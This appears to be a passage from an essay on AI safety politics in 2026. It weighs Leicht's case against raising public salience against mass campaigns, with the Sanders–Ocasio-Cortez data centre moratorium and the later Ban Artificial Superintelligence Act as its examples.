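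The first three steps fit what has happened. Data centres became an election issue through electricity bills, and AI super PACs ran advertisements about Trump. The argument is weaker on the benefits of low public attention, because policymaking can be volatile and imprecise even when hardly any voters are involved. Leicht himself gives the best example. In 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed banks, the banks went to the Treasury, and an administration that had promised to leave AI alone suddenly intervened. He told ChinaTalk that the resulting arrangements concentrate far too much on cyberattacks. Early access to a model lets defenders repair their software before criminals can use the model, but nobody can stockpile a vaccine for every pathogen that a future model might design. He attributes the overreaction to the government having built no expertise beforehand,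 which supports his advice to prepare.

Leicht calls raising salience a way of increasing variance, meaning it makes both very good and very bad results more likely. Whether that is worth doing depends partly on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Suppose quiet bargaining has a 40% chance of producing a modest law and otherwise produces nothing, while a mass campaign has a 15% chance of producing a strong law, a 25% chance of a botched one and a 60% chance of nothing. These numbers and the values in the table are invented.

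| | Modest law | Strong law | Botched law | Average result of bargaining | Average result of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks a modest law would do most of the work | +10 | +15 | −10 | +4.0 | −0.25 |
| Thinks only a strong law would prevent disaster | +1 | +100 | −10 | +0.4 | +12.5 |

Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still choose opposite strategies. Leicht accepts that people who see a very high chance of doom will take whatever progress they can get. He mostly disputes the 15% figure, and puts the chance that the best-known popular proposal so far will succeed at about zero.

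### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced that proposal on 25 March 2026. U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the draft text, would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public
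- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or harming the environment
- let affected communities reject a data centre, end subsidies and guarantee union jobs.

The first condition is the only one mainly about safety. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls the list "a progressive policy grab bag", which seems fair. If Congress passed the strictest safety law in the world but left out union jobs, the moratorium would continue. Meanwhile, companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. The definition of an AI data centre is also loose. It includes any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling, so a large weather-forecasting computer might count.

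Leicht uses the bill to show how a popular cause changes an idea. He thinks the Democratic left would have turned against AI anyway, because AI fits its long-standing case against unrestrained corporations. Safety campaigners reached these politicians early and put some of their own concerns into the message. Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, a month before the announcement. Leicht admits this sounds like success, but he considers the policy unsound and says even people who might have supported it ended up defending only its power to "send a message". He would have preferred campaigners to work out in advance what a democratic socialist could sensibly say about AI, workers and redistribution.

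*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to Leicht's first essay on the bill, *Press Play To Continue*, disputes his claim that a popular pause would lack export controls and limits on internal use. Leicht was wrong about export controls. A reader pointed out that the bill does contain them, since it would ban sales of AI chips to any country without comparable laws. Those laws cover everything from product approval to union jobs, so hardly any country would qualify, and a literal reading would cut off most American allies. Leicht was right about internal use, because the bill requires approval only for products that a company wants to release.

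The bill's supporters can fairly say that they never expected it to pass. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WRTV, called it unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Ocasio-Cortez still introduced a House version in June. An extreme proposal can make a milder one look reasonable. Elmore's example was animal welfare, where some groups protest against meat companies and others negotiate with them. Leicht's essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people can tell them apart. In AI safety the two often share donors and friends, and opponents have good reason to treat them as one group. No one has measured whether radicals help moderates more than they hurt them in AI.

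### Party division, credibility and wasted money

Publicity can turn a shared worry into a partisan cause. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted in the 2023 debate that the decision to lift one would become "a highly politicized culture war issue" with little connection to safety research. Elmore shared the concern, imagining that if Trump endorsed the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents would want nothing to do with it. But she argued that AI would become a partisan issue anyway, and that a movement with members from both sides would suffer less.

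Climate change shows how severe partisan division can become, and the parties have already moved apart on how fast AI should develop. But quiet bargaining doesn't prevent division either. The sharpest split on AI followed statements by company leaders and the president, whom no campaign group controls. A mass movement can reduce the danger by recruiting conservatives early, as long as it doesn't then ask them to support a purely left-wing programme. This condition is a problem for themayadecline's advice, whose message and tactics come from the populist left.

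Experts can also lose credibility if their warnings seem premature. Leicht argues that a movement forms around fixed demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement organised around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, the most powerful model on the market in early 2023, would have a useless demand today. The letter of 2023 asked for nearly that, and companies have since trained far stronger models without the catastrophe some signatories feared. This doesn't seem to have discredited the warning, since governments and the companies now take it more seriously than they did then. A campaign that had predicted disaster by a particular date would have lost more credibility.

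Leicht's other worry about credibility is that politicians discount public anger if they think somebody arranged it. He argues that the vote against the ban on state AI laws impressed senators because the opposition looked spontaneous, and that paid organisers would have spoiled that impression. His worry has some merit, since David Sacks quickly called Jacob Coxon's resignation "orchestrated". But opponents can make that accusation whether or not there is a campaign.

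A movement also has to answer for people it doesn't control. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and Transformer reports that the young man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might have feared. That view is reasonable, but a single attack can undo much of a movement's work with officials.

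Warnings about powerful AI may also encourage people to build it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the risk of extinction, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. This objection is strongest against persuading powerful people directly. Unlike most voters, a billionaire who reads that AI could overpower a country can start a laboratory, and a defence minister may decide to build such AI first. ControlAI tells parliamentarians that superintelligence threatens national security, which some of them could take as a reason to race to build it. By 2026, though, investors and governments mostly knew already that AI was powerful, so new warnings probably add little to the rivalry.

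Finally, the money may have no lasting effect, since most persuasion fades within weeks. Elmore pointed out that protests and open letters rely more on effort and volunteers than on money, and a local group can keep meeting after news coverage declines. On this evidence, an early campaign should fund organisers before advertisements. Leicht would go further and fund narrow groups that speak for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode AI, which has used its background in youth activism to campaign against AI-generated sexual images of children.

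### Is it legitimate to keep an issue quiet?

Leicht advises more than saying little in public. In *Seductive Salience* he also proposes that companies and pro-regulation groups coordinate some of their political spending to keep politicians from raising issues that need careful compromise. He says this is possible because politicians have little invested in a topic before they take it up, so donors can easily persuade them to talk about something else.

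He knows that this would delay the public's say, and writes that the objection "keeps me up, too". He answers that elected representatives in a republic have some right to try to find a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge them on the result. He would give policymakers until at least the 2028 presidential election, and compares this to tidying a room before its owner comes to inspect it.

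Much policymaking on low-salience issues is ordinary representative government. Legislators settle most technical questions without consulting voters, and few people want a public vote on how engineers should test an aircraft engine. It is hard for legislators to override the public's will on a question the public has never considered, because people have not yet formed a view.

But voters can judge a senator's record only if they know about it. Someone who has never heard of a computing threshold won't punish a senator for setting it too high, and is even less likely to find out if donors have paid to keep the subject out of campaigns. The next election may also come too late to undo the harm. If a bad rule lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model in 2027, nobody can take the weights back after the 2028 election.

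The more common reply is that quiet bargaining favours whoever is already taking part in it. McCoy told Transformer that AI safety advocates' own concerns will be left out unless they take ordinary politics seriously. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, has criticised the field for relying too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He said outsiders can't easily tell good intentions from "deliberate power-seeking", because the two tend to produce the same results. Companies and rich donors who agree on a bill in private may each believe they represent the public, though neither was elected to do so.

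The same goes for many loud campaigns. A few donors can pay for a public movement as easily as for a team of lobbyists, and they then choose what voters hear about. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, objects that a solution made without people in countries such as India is unlikely to benefit them. An American mass movement wouldn't give them a vote in Congress either. *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), an essay in Le Grand Continent, also warns that public anger could bring to power those who would use AI as an instrument of absolute domination. That is a reason to care who leads the public argument, but it doesn't show that silence is safer, because a demagogue can find angry voters without help from safety groups.

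A fairer test is whether people already have a view. In several polls, large majorities have said that AI is moving too fast and that they want safety rules. Donors who keep politicians from discussing those aims help the government ignore public opinion. But most people have no view yet on the wording of an exemption, so officials have a better claim to settle it first. They could strengthen that claim by publishing drafts, listing everyone they met and putting an end date on the deal. GAAIA's ban on state laws, for example, would end after three years, though states would lose the power to add protections until then.

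Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, like Leicht, worry about the gap between technology and politics, but they want to hold back AI until the public has debated it. Their office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that slowing AI would "give democracy a chance to catch up". Leicht would instead delay the debate until officials understand the technology.

### After September 2026

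On 3 September 2026 Sanders announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would make that ban permanent and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The regulator, a cabinet-level agency, would monitor the most powerful models, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

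Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made news at almost the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, covered both in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* and wrote that it was suddenly "not so crazy" to think such a ban might pass. The ban has not passed, but it is a more serious attempt to deal with loss of control than the data-centre bill of March. It regulates AI systems rather than data centres, and the pause would end when the regulator was ready, with no conditions about union jobs or electricity bills.

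This fits poorly with Leicht's argument, which implies that AI safety will get lost among other grievances as politicians take it up. Sanders's language still matches that prediction, since the announcement uses the phrase "AI oligarchs", but his proposals moved towards safety between March and September. Leicht also told ChinaTalk in August that he doubted catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, but it was widely covered in the news a few weeks later.

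Leicht can still point to the drafting. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The other covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release describes systems that "surpass" human intelligence, which is much narrower. A lawyer could argue that chatbots already match people across a broad range of tasks, and under the second definition the bill might permanently ban them. Congress could fix this by deleting a few words, but it is the kind of mistake Leicht expects from bills written for a large audience.

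The surge is also weak evidence for mass campaigns. It followed the resignation of one employee, and no march or advertisement had a comparable effect. It also did little to change what voters ranked first. Campaigners can reasonably claim that their earlier work had made the warning easier to believe, and that their direct contact with Sanders helped ensure a politician had a bill on extinction when the news broke. Those claims support persuading policymakers and preparing proposals at least as much as they support raising mass attention.

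Leicht's forecast for the elections did better. He told ChinaTalk that the midterms might be fairly quiet on AI because politicians didn't yet know where public opinion was heading or what to ask for. He thought both parties would study the results and feel in 2027 that they could not face another election having done nothing. Campaigners would then have the same few months to get a usable draft to the right people, whether they wanted to raise salience or avoid it. Many politicians are still undecided. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided a direct answer in August on Sanders's proposed pause, and reported that some party strategists feared the issue would catch them unprepared.
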